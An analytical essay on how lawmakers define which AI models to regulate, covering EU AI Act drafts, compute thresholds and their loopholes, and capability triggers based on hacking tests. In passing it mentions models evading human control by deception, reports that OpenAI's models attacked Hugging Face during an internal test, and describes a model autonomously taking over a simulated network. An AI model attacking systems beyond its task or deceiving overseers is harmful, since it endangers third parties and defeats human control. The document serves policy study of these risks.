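The negotiators produced the final structure between mid-October and early December 2023. Three drafts show how quickly it changed. The Council of the EU's note of 17 October 2023 contains an outline, and its note of 28 November contains a full legal text. The third draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dates from 6 December, when the last round of talks began.

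| | 17 October | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the upper tier | Compute expected of the best models of 2024–25 | 10²⁶ FLOP; also 10,000 business users in the EU | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Evaluation with standardised protocols | All models | All models | Upper tier only |
| Adversarial testing | Upper tier, by outside testers whom the EU has vetted | To be documented "where applicable" | Upper tier, with no outside testers required |
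| Regular checks by independent auditors | Upper tier | Not among the duties | Not among the duties |
| Energy use | Not mentioned | Governments asked if codes could cover it | Upper tier must track and report it |

The October outline also had a separate tier for widely used products, with a suggested threshold of 10,000 business users or 45 million end users. Under that tier, OpenAI would have had outside testing and risk-management duties for ChatGPT because of its popularity, regardless of GPT-4's abilities. By 28 November the number of business users had become a second test for placing models in the upper tier, but by 6 December it no longer was.

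Most of these cuts favoured the companies. In October the negotiators wanted outsiders to attack and audit the most advanced models, but by December they were content to let the companies test their own. The reason does not appear in any of the three drafts, and nobody has shown whether the lobbyists, the three governments or the shortage of qualified testers was decisive. The Commission kept a power to evaluate models itself, but that is weaker than requiring companies to submit to regular checks.

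### Where 10²⁵ came from

In the October note, officials said they wanted a threshold based on training compute because no tools existed for predicting or measuring the capabilities of the most advanced models. They acknowledged that the research behind using compute as a proxy for capabilities covered only language models, and they wanted the EU to replace the proxy once better measures existed.

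The first number came from outside Europe. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces it to a prominent July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, which gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a "simple approach". President Biden used the same figure in his executive order at the end of October, and it appeared in the Council's draft four weeks later. The negotiators discussed values from 10²¹ to 10²⁶, a 100,000-fold range.

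The negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP some time in the eight days after 28 November. The December draft gives no reason. The most likely reason is that they wanted the law to cover an existing model. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) wrote on 9 December that, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two others exceeded the new threshold. A threshold of 10²⁶ would probably have covered no model on sale. If the negotiators did want to cover an existing model, their aim had changed since October, when they wanted a figure that matched the models of the next two years.

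So we know when the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold was set, but no justification for it was recorded. No one had found that models become dangerous at that level, and none of the drafts suggests otherwise. Hacker thought the threshold was too high because it left out too many models. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, thought the EU would be surprised by how many companies it covered, since many had already spent more than $10 million on a training run and very few had spent $100 million. Both views were reasonable, Hacker's for 2023 and Clark's for the years after. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models were about to cross the threshold, and the Commission had not committed to changing it.

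### What the deal required and what it left vague

The negotiators agreed shortly before midnight on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks, according to Agence Europe. Every maker of a GPAI model would have to keep technical documentation, give customers the information they needed to build on the model safely, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. GPT-4 presumably fell into the upper tier, so OpenAI would also have had to meet that tier's additional requirements, including adversarial testing.

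These duties are sensible, but the definitions behind them are circular. The December draft defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a "systemic risk" as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. OpenAI had published a list of GPT-4's risks, such as false statements, bias and help with weapons, but *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that researchers had already found most of them in smaller models. A company that would rather not deal with such a risk can therefore argue that it is not "specific" to advanced models.

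The drafters also required evaluation under "standardised protocols" without naming any, because none existed. The 28 November draft had been more explicit about this uncertainty, defining the upper tier partly as models whose outputs "may not be known and understood" at release. That phrase was gone by 6 December. The negotiators left most of the detail to a code of practice and let companies argue that a model above the threshold posed no systemic risk.

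### Was it luck or good lawmaking?

Schrepel holds that the repair worked only because the EU had not yet adopted the Act when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He argues that broad wording can cover new variations on a familiar product, but that no interpretation could fit a general-purpose model into categories based on purpose. If the Act had passed earlier, its structure would have been fixed around those categories.

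Uuk sees the process more favorably, as an example of how lawmaking should work. In his account, people noticed the gap in 2021, the Council had agreed on some duties by late 2022, and ChatGPT only made the problem "politically impossible to ignore". The institutions then revised the draft and set up an AI Office that can keep the rules up to date.

The drafts support Uuk on the first part. The Slovenian text alone shows that officials knew about general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT. But they first drafted an exemption for it, and then a promise to write rules later. No one in the institutions wrote binding duties for the model itself until after ChatGPT. The negotiators could still do so then mainly because Parliament was running late. In November 2022 it expected its committees to vote in the first quarter of 2023, but the full Parliament did not vote until June. If Parliament had moved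 faster, the Council's weaker version might have become law.

Schrepel is therefore right about the timing, but he gives Parliament too much of the credit. He writes that it responded by introducing the Act's chapter on GPAI models, with thresholds based on computing power. In fact, Parliament, the Council and the Commission all wrote parts of the chapter. Parliament had been the slowest of the three, but it made the decisive change by moving the duties from the system to the model. Its position had no compute threshold. That came from the autumn negotiations, first in a Council note and then in Commission drafts. The idea that makers of general-purpose AI should have duties at all goes back to the French text of May 2022.

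His word "only" is also too strong. The EU can amend an Act after adopting it, as it did with the Omnibus in 2026, though a new chapter on the most valuable products of the world's largest companies would have been much harder to pass than that postponement. The outcome would also have depended on which version of the Act had passed. The EU would have needed a new law to regulate models under the Commission's original proposal, but under the Council's version of November 2022, the Commission could at least have written rules for general-purpose systems with high-risk uses.

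Neither writer can yet show that the added chapter on general-purpose AI succeeded, because the Commission could not enforce the chapter's duties until 2 August 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT appeared. The chapter could still prove poor even though negotiators added it in time.

### China's separate measures

China moved much faster than the EU. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. It and six other agencies issued the final rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July, and they took effect on 15 August. By then the EU's negotiators had held only two political meetings on the AI Act.

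The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and leave out research and internal use. A company offering a chatbot there must use lawfully obtained training data, label generated images and video, and act against illegal content. If the service can influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The rules require output to reflect "core socialist values", so much of their purpose is political censorship.

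The regulator could move fast because it did not need a legislative vote. It relied on existing laws on cybersecurity, data protection and other matters, and left its earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media in place. It also quickly corrected its April proposal that companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data, which no developer of a large language model could do. In July it asked instead for effective measures to improve accuracy.

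This shows that a separate instrument can be fast and easy to revise, but the comparison with the EU is limited. The Chinese agencies mostly regulated the content that services provide to the public, which they had decades of practice doing, and did not have to decide which abilities make a model dangerous. Drafters in a democracy also can't match that speed without giving up the open debate and parliamentary vote that slowed the EU. The "interim" label is no reassurance either, because the agencies set no end date for the measures.

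### The drafter's options

Drafters who encounter a new capability partway through can extend an existing category to cover it. This is quick and leaves the structure of the bill intact. The French presidency tried a moderate version, and Parliament's leading members tried a drastic one. But the duties in that category were designed for something else. The high-risk rules were written for companies that know what their product is for, so they either fail to cover the maker of a general model or require it to prepare for every use anyone might think of. Extending a category works when the new product differs from the old ones only in degree, as a better face-recognition system would.

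Adding a chapter lets the drafter write duties that fit the new capability. The EU eventually did this, and I don't think the result is bad, given the time available.

Adding the chapter during drafting meant writing it in haste and put the rest of the bill at risk. The most important number changed tenfold in eight days with no recorded reason, and a dispute over a few very large models nearly defeated rules for thousands of ordinary products. A drafter who adds such a chapter should keep it short, prefer duties to test and report, and record the reason for each threshold so that a later regulator can tell when it no longer holds.

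Delegating the question to a regulator allows more time to decide, but it suits a detail that will change, such as a threshold, better than the basic choice of whom to regulate. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, made this objection in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), arguing that such a central question belonged in the legislative process. Bitkom had its own reasons to object, since it opposed including general-purpose AI in the Act at all, but the objection is sound. Companies would not have known their obligations until the Commission acted, and the lobbying would have moved somewhere less visible.

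Regulating the new capability in a separate law keeps the dispute over it out of the original bill. In the EU, a separate law proposed in early 2023 could have passed in mid-2024, about when the AI Act did, if it had taken the average 17 months for a law agreed at first reading. It would probably have taken longer, because the subject was so contested and the 2024 elections would have interrupted the process. Two laws also need matching definitions, or a company could be covered by neither. This option makes most sense when the original bill is nearly finished and useful without rules for the new capability.

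Leaving the capability out is the easiest choice in the short term, and sometimes the right one, if existing law covers the likely harms or if nobody can yet say what a duty should achieve. The Slovenian exemption shows a less obvious drawback. It shifted the duties to the companies that built products on the model, which had the least information about it and the least power to fix it. A drafter who exempts the model's maker should at least require it to give those companies what they need to comply.

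## Choosing which models the law covers

A law that puts duties on the makers of AI models has to make clear to each company whether its model is covered. A definition that is too narrow leaves out dangerous models, while one that is too wide makes companies spend money testing models that could never have done much harm. Mistakes can now be expensive in the EU, where the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

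### What a definition can measure

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, lists the possible elements of a definition in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*: training compute and other technical inputs, measured capability, risk, novelty to regulators, and the context of use, including the number of users. Bommasani and colleagues add the size of the developer. They also advise drafters to check how early a quantity can be known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it.

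| Element | What someone must know | When they can know it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Before training, as an estimate | Misses capable models that needed little compute |
| Measured capability | Results of agreed tests | After training | Tests overlook abilities or measure them badly |
| Risk | Likelihood and size of the harm | After release, if ever | Estimates are too broad to give a line |
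| Novelty to regulators | What regulators already understand | After they have studied similar models | Regulators overrate their understanding |
| Number of users | Customers or business users | After release | Misses dangerous models with few users |
| Developer size | Revenue or staff | Before training | Misses small companies with powerful models |

Drafters like compute thresholds in large part because of timing. A developer budgets for compute in advance, so it can know months ahead that it will have duties, and the law can attach duties to the training itself. A threshold based on users can't support duties during training, because a company might not learn that its model is covered until a year after release. By then it is too late to follow a rule about choosing the training data.

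Compute is an indirect measure of risk, because legislators use it as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations* cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A company planning a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could trim it to 9.9 × 10²⁴ and end up with almost the same model but far fewer duties in the EU. Compute also varies widely between types of model. The research group Epoch AI identified no image generators above 10²⁵ FLOP, although people were already using image generators to make the abusive pictures that the EU banned in 2026.

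Measuring capability directly removes one of the two steps, and a capability test does not go out of date when developers learn to train more cheaply. Bommasani and colleagues compare this with the American limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million. That limit works because competent laboratories get the same answer when they measure lead. Benchmarks for general-purpose models are far less reliable. Developers also cannot run them until the model exists, which is too late for a rule about how to train it.

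Legislators want to reduce risk, and a definition based on it could leave out a very capable model that someone had shown to be safe. But Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and tend to give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Suppose one expert puts a model's yearly chance of causing a disaster at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. If the law covers models above 1 in 1,000, the company would have an incentive to hire the second expert so that its model isn't covered.

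The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The legislature used this definition to describe what companies must assess, and sensibly chose simpler measures to decide which companies must do so.

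A definition based on novelty would cover models that regulators do not yet understand. The US Toxic Substances Control Act works this way for chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the country, and a company needs a licence to make any substance that isn't on the list. A similar AI law would stop covering models as regulators became familiar with them.

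For a legislature worried about uncharacterized capabilities, the most direct definition would cover models that are still unfamiliar. The EU's negotiators came close to this in their draft of 28 November 2023, which referred to outputs that "may not be known and understood". But developers keep changing their models and connecting them to new tools, whereas a chemical stays the same substance. Somebody would also have to decide when a model had become familiar. *Legal Considerations* concludes that such a law would probably need either a proxy for unknown capabilities or a regulator who sorts models by a set procedure.

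Thresholds based on user numbers suit harms that grow with use. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, puts its heaviest duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. It also argues that a compute threshold may miss small models deeply embedded in critical infrastructure and catch huge models that hardly anyone has built into anything.

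Choosing models by their number of users makes sense for harms such as discrimination and false information, which do most of their damage through volume. The argument is much weaker for weapons and hacking, where one user may be enough to do the damage. The number of customers made no difference when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Developers who publish their models' weights also often don't know how many users they have.

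Thresholds based on company size are common in other fields. American workplace safety rules, for instance, partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. A small staff limits how many workers a firm can injure, but not what its model can do. Bommasani and colleagues advise against such generic thresholds. They point to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with influential models, and add that a size threshold could also catch a large company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

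### Counting the operations

For a typical language model, a good approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights, and tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

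Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and far below the usual American threshold of 10²⁶. With half as much training data, the total would be 6 × 10²⁴, which is below both.

Some models are "sparse", meaning that only some of their parameters process each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. A sparse model with 2 trillion parameters that uses a tenth of them for each token needs the same compute as the model above, but a legislator who looked only at parameter count would think it ten times as large.

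Developers know how much compute they used to train a model, but outsiders often have to estimate it. Where a company publishes the size of its model and its training data, as Meta did for Llama 3.1-405B, Epoch AI can calculate the compute fairly precisely (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP). For many companies that don't publish these details, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch tested this method on Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model whose compute it already knew, the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, so the method placed the model above the EU's threshold when it was actually below it.

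A regulator therefore needs the power to demand the figures, or to get them from the data centres where companies train their models. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which companies showed no sign of complying and outsiders could not tell whether they had to.

### The definitions side by side

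President Biden's Executive Order 14110 contained two definitions. The broader one covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model still met the definition if the company released it with safeguards.

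Nobody could apply that test with much certainty, so the order also included a temporary definition for the reporting duty. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, with more than 10²³. The biology threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because the drafters thought a specialised model could be dangerous at a smaller scale. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended both definitions.

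The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024.

The final version replaced the second condition with a cost threshold. To be covered, a model had to be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that compute had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but not the cost thresholds.

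*Article 51* of the EU AI Act places a general-purpose AI model in the Act's upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with appropriate technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities. This presumption is normally enough to bring a model in, but a model below the threshold can also qualify.

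The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, so the company has to show why a model above the threshold should be exempt. If the Commission discovers a model with systemic risk that nobody has reported, it can designate the model itself. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.52*, a compliance guide, the provider of a designated model can later ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

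Better Regulation's *Annex XIII* lists what the European Commission must consider before it designates a model. The list covers the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, benchmark results and the model's reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. In its answers to common questions, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

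These criteria let the Commission consider almost anything relevant, which makes its decisions hard to predict. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, the methods for identifying when a general-purpose AI model might pose systemic risks were still unfinished. The Commission's Joint Research Centre began assembling experts the next month to develop them (JRC, 2025).

SB 53 uses both training compute and company size to decide who it covers. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes. Every developer of such a model must report serious incidents and publish some basic information about the model. The duties on safety frameworks and risk assessments apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more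 than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to meet industry objections, according to a copy of the Assembly committee's analysis on the site of California Compute (2025). Companies can easily tell whether they exceed the threshold, but a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors would still count as small if it had not yet sold anything. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

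Some hypothetical models show how much the choice of definition matters. The table assumes that the state agency would have left SB 1047's compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

| Model | EO 14110 (temporary) | SB 1047, May 2024 | SB 1047, final | AI Act, upper tier | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, modest ability | No | No | No | Presumed | No |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, cost $200 million, company with $2 billion revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Presumed | Yes, all duties |
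| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2030, cost $25 million, start-up with $50 million revenue | Yes | Yes | No | Presumed | Yes, basic duties |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as capable as a 10²⁶ model of 2024 | No | Yes | No | Possible, through capability or designation | No |
| 5 × 10²³ FLOP, trained on genomes | Yes | No | No | Unlikely, as not general-purpose | No |

All five definitions cover the obvious case, the expensive model from a large company. Every other model in the table falls under some definitions but not others.

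### How the cost floor changed SB 1047

California's legislators rewrote SB 1047's definition of a covered model after opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation. The May version covered models above either the compute threshold or the capability threshold, while the final bill covered only models above both the compute threshold and the cost floor.

The May version added an "or" to the definition, which widened it to cover capable models that were cheap to train. The final version added an "and", which narrowed it to exclude models trained with a lot of compute after compute had become cheap, since these might by then be harmless.

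The cost floor made no immediate difference, because training with 10²⁶ operations already cost more than $100 million in 2024, but its effect would have grown with time. Suppose such a training run cost exactly $100 million in 2024, the price of compute halves every two years, and there is no inflation. By 2030 the price will have halved three times, so a developer could use 8 × 10²⁶ operations before reaching the $100 million floor. If better methods also halve the compute needed for a given ability every 16 months, then after 72 months, matching a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take only 10²⁶ ÷ 2^(72/16), or about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

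Under these assumptions, by 2030 the law would apply only to models trained with at least about 180 times the compute needed to match the weakest model it covered in 2024. Only the legislature could have corrected this, because the cost floor was in the statute.

There was still a good reason for the floor. In the same scenario, a university could train a 10²⁶-operation model in 2030 for $12.5 million, and the May version would have subjected it to rules meant for the richest companies in the world. The capability clause was also flawed, because it required a comparison with models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024, and there don't seem to have been any. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, knew of none at the end of 2024. The first in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is xAI's Grok-3, from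 February 2025.

California could have kept both protections by covering any model that either exceeded the compute threshold and the cost floor or performed as well as a named existing model. That would have made the definition longer and the benchmarks harder to agree on, but the definition would still have covered some models as prices fell and methods improved.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

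If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every *h* months, they cut it tenfold in *h* × log₂10, or about 3.3*h*, months. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ after about 53 months if the halving time is 16 months, or after about 27 months if it is 8.

The current rate may be close to the faster case. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, credits Epoch AI with an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 6 to 12 months, which implies that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls tenfold in 20 to 40 months. The figure is second-hand, and progress is unlikely to be equally fast for every ability. Even the slow end is a problem for the EU, whose negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. Three years later, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations at that time using about 1.3 ×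 10²⁴ operations at the slow end, or about 1.6 × 10²³ at the fast end.

Meanwhile, training compute has grown about 4.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, or nearly a hundredfold over three years if the trend holds. More and more models therefore cross any fixed threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024. A later Epoch count, with entries up to mid-2025, lists 33 above 10²⁵ and another 22 that might be. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶. Epoch calls its Opus 4 estimate speculative and thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, so the model could be on either side of the American threshold.

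The numbers are certainly higher by now. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch counts only separate training runs, so a law that counted every fine-tuned version would cover many more models.

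Drafters have a reason to lower the compute threshold, because better methods mean that dangerous abilities need less compute each year. But the number of models is also growing, and a regulator cannot look closely at hundreds of them, so there is also a reason to raise it.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the law is for. If the legislature is worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, that ability is no less dangerous when it becomes cheaper to develop, so the threshold should fall, and the law will eventually apply to a great many companies. If the legislature is worried about abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise with the leading models, and the law can stop covering older ones.

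The May version of SB 1047 tied coverage to a fixed level of ability, that of 2024. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its upper tier is supposed to rise as those models improve, but its compute figure stays fixed until someone changes it. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definition every year to keep pace with the most advanced models.

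A legislature could also set a moving threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Epoch AI expects only about 11 notable models a year to be that close to the largest run in 2030. This would keep the regulator's workload small, but the law would stop covering a model merely because someone had built a bigger one. Developers would also have trouble planning, because they would need to know how much compute their competitors had secretly used.

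### Ways around a compute threshold

Some techniques make a model more capable than its training compute suggests. Pistillo and Villalobos call these techniques potential legal loopholes. But developers have ordinary commercial reasons to use them, so a capable model can fall below a compute threshold even if no one intends to evade the law.

*Fine-tuning* is the easiest gap to close. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tunes it with another 14%, or 1.26 × 10²⁵. The total is just over the 10²⁶ threshold in Executive Order 14110, but the order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning raised a language model's general performance by a significant amount, about 2%, once it reached 14.4% of the original compute. They recommended counting fine-tuning only above 15%, which would have kept this model below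 the threshold. SB 53 is stricter and counts all fine-tuning compute.

A harder case is a company that fine-tunes someone else's published model with little compute. SB 53 applies to a person who has used, or intends to use, the required compute, so it probably doesn't reach such a company. But a little fine-tuning can make a model much better at a narrow task, and many of the dangers legislators worry about involve narrow tasks.

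In *distillation*, a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of an existing "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar forms of reuse can save up to about 90% of the compute. A student trained with 10²⁵ operations could then match a model trained with 10²⁶. They want regulators to correct for the saving when calculating a model's compute. That is reasonable in principle, but compute is attractive mainly because a company can look it up, and the corrected figure would depend on a disputed estimate.

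*Model expansion* means enlarging a trained model and continuing its training instead of starting again. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces training compute by 20 to 76%. At the upper end, a developer could match the abilities of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 2.4 × 10²⁵.

The most serious gap comes from the computing power a model uses after training, while it works on an answer. Reasoning models use it to write out long chains of intermediate steps, and a developer can also have a model try many times and pick the best attempt. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of compute on each answer usually lets a developer train with about 100 times less. For mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the efficient amount can let a developer train with 1,000 to 10,000 times less. They caution that these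 estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one go, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can use much more compute on each answer. He found that the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging rules all ignored compute used after training. His article draws on Pistillo and Villalobos, so it is not independent evidence for the size of the reduction in training compute.

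The developer or user has to pay for this extra compute with every answer. That can quickly cancel out the saving in training for a company with millions of customers, but it may be a bargain for someone who needs the answer to a single hard question, such as how to break into a particular network. The gap is therefore widest for the uses that would most worry a legislator concerned about security.

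### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that if legislators use training compute at all, it may work best as a cheap first filter for finding companies to examine more closely. Ansari calls the thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that is not enough on its own. Under this approach, regulators would use compute to identify companies, then use test results or other evidence to decide whether each one has heavier duties.

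A law can use compute to select the companies it covers and risk to decide what they must do. This makes the choice in Newsom's veto message, between regulating by cost and computations and regulating by actual risk, less stark. SB 1047 partly took this approach, because it would have required developers above its thresholds to assess whether their models could cause critical harm.

Treating a compute threshold as a first filter answers the complaint that it catches harmless models, because a company can show at the next stage that its model is harmless. It does not answer the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the threshold never reaches the next stage. Doctors have the same problem with screening tests, where they can tolerate false alarms if the follow-up is cheap but can't follow up a case the test missed.

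A first filter should therefore have a low threshold and light duties. A threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is better than 10²⁶ if crossing it triggers little more than a notification and some basic tests. The EU uses the lower threshold but imposes the full set of upper-tier duties unless the company successfully argues for an exemption. SB 53's fairly light duties and high threshold place little burden on companies, but the high threshold makes it a poor filter.

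A low threshold will still miss some models, such as a small one trained on genomes, so the law also needs a way to cover a model regardless of its compute. Of these laws and bills, only the AI Act lets a regulator do this case by case, through the Commission's power to designate models. The scientific panel that advises the Commission can alert it to a model, which helps if the panel notices the model in time. The disadvantage of designation is that a company below the threshold can't be sure it will stay outside the upper tier.

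## Starting duties when a model shows a dangerous capability

A *capability trigger* starts a duty when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, whereas a compute threshold depends on how the developer trained the model. AI companies wrote capability triggers into their own safety policies before legislatures took much interest. OpenAI published its first in December 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that each of its member firms has a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It adds that setting thresholds for those threats, and judging whether a model has crossed them, can be hard.

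### Building the trigger

Hacking is a good example because events in 2026 tested triggers for it. The drafter starts by naming the capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the company's definition of "Critical" ability in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

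This describes the danger well, but testers still have to guess how many systems count as "many", so the drafter also has to choose a test and a passing level. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to take over on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. If a law had required success in half the attempts, the model would not have met the trigger, even though a criminal who could make ten attempts would need only one to succeed.

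A test can also miss an ability if it allows too few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds one time in ten. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a tester who stops at ten attempts will often miss the ability. After thirty attempts, the chance of a miss falls to 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Attackers can usually try again, so a rule on hacking should treat a single success as evidence of the capability and require enough attempts to find one. It should also specify the computing budget and whether the developer switches off the model's safeguards for the test.

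The drafter then has to say who tests the model and when. The developer can test earliest, but it has an interest in the result. An outside laboratory needs access and time, and a developer in a hurry may give it little of either. Testing can take place during training, before the developer's staff use the model, before release and after each major upgrade.

Finally, the drafter attaches a consequence, which can be anything from a letter to the regulator to a ban on release. A ban has a drawback here, because people who defend software can use the same ability to find and fix flaws. Limiting the model to vetted users keeps some of that benefit.

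A complete rule might require a developer to let a licensed laboratory run the model against a current test network thirty times, with its safeguards off, before anyone else outside the company uses it. If the model succeeded even once, the developer would have to tell the regulator within three days and limit access to vetted users until the laboratory had tried and failed to break the safeguards.

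To tie duties to a dangerous capability, a legislature has to name the capability, which is hard when nobody has characterized it. A duty triggered by hacking ability does not cover a danger the drafter never thought of. Requiring companies to look for unexpected abilities and report them can partly address this, but such a duty has no defined standard for compliance, so a regulator will struggle to prove that a company broke it.

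### Who fills in the steps

Existing laws mostly leave these steps to the developers. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice names four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each area, the developer defines its own "systemic risk tiers", which must be measurable, be described in terms of capabilities and include at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. The developer also estimates when its model will reach the next tier, which gives the regulator some warning.

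California's SB 53 requires less, because a large developer chooses the thresholds in its own framework and does not have to set tiers or forecast when it will reach them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same approach after amendments brought it close to SB 53.

| Step | EU code | SB 53 and RAISE | FRONTIER bill, emergency orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capability | Code names risks, developer defines tiers | Developer, within a legal definition of catastrophic risk | Bill names only the risk |
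| Choose test and passing level | Developer | Developer | Secretary of Commerce, case by case |
| Test the model | Developer, normally with outside evaluators | Developer, which must explain its use of outsiders | Anyone whose evidence the Secretary accepts |
| Consequence | Developer's planned safeguards, or no release | Developer's planned safeguards | Government suspends or restricts the model |

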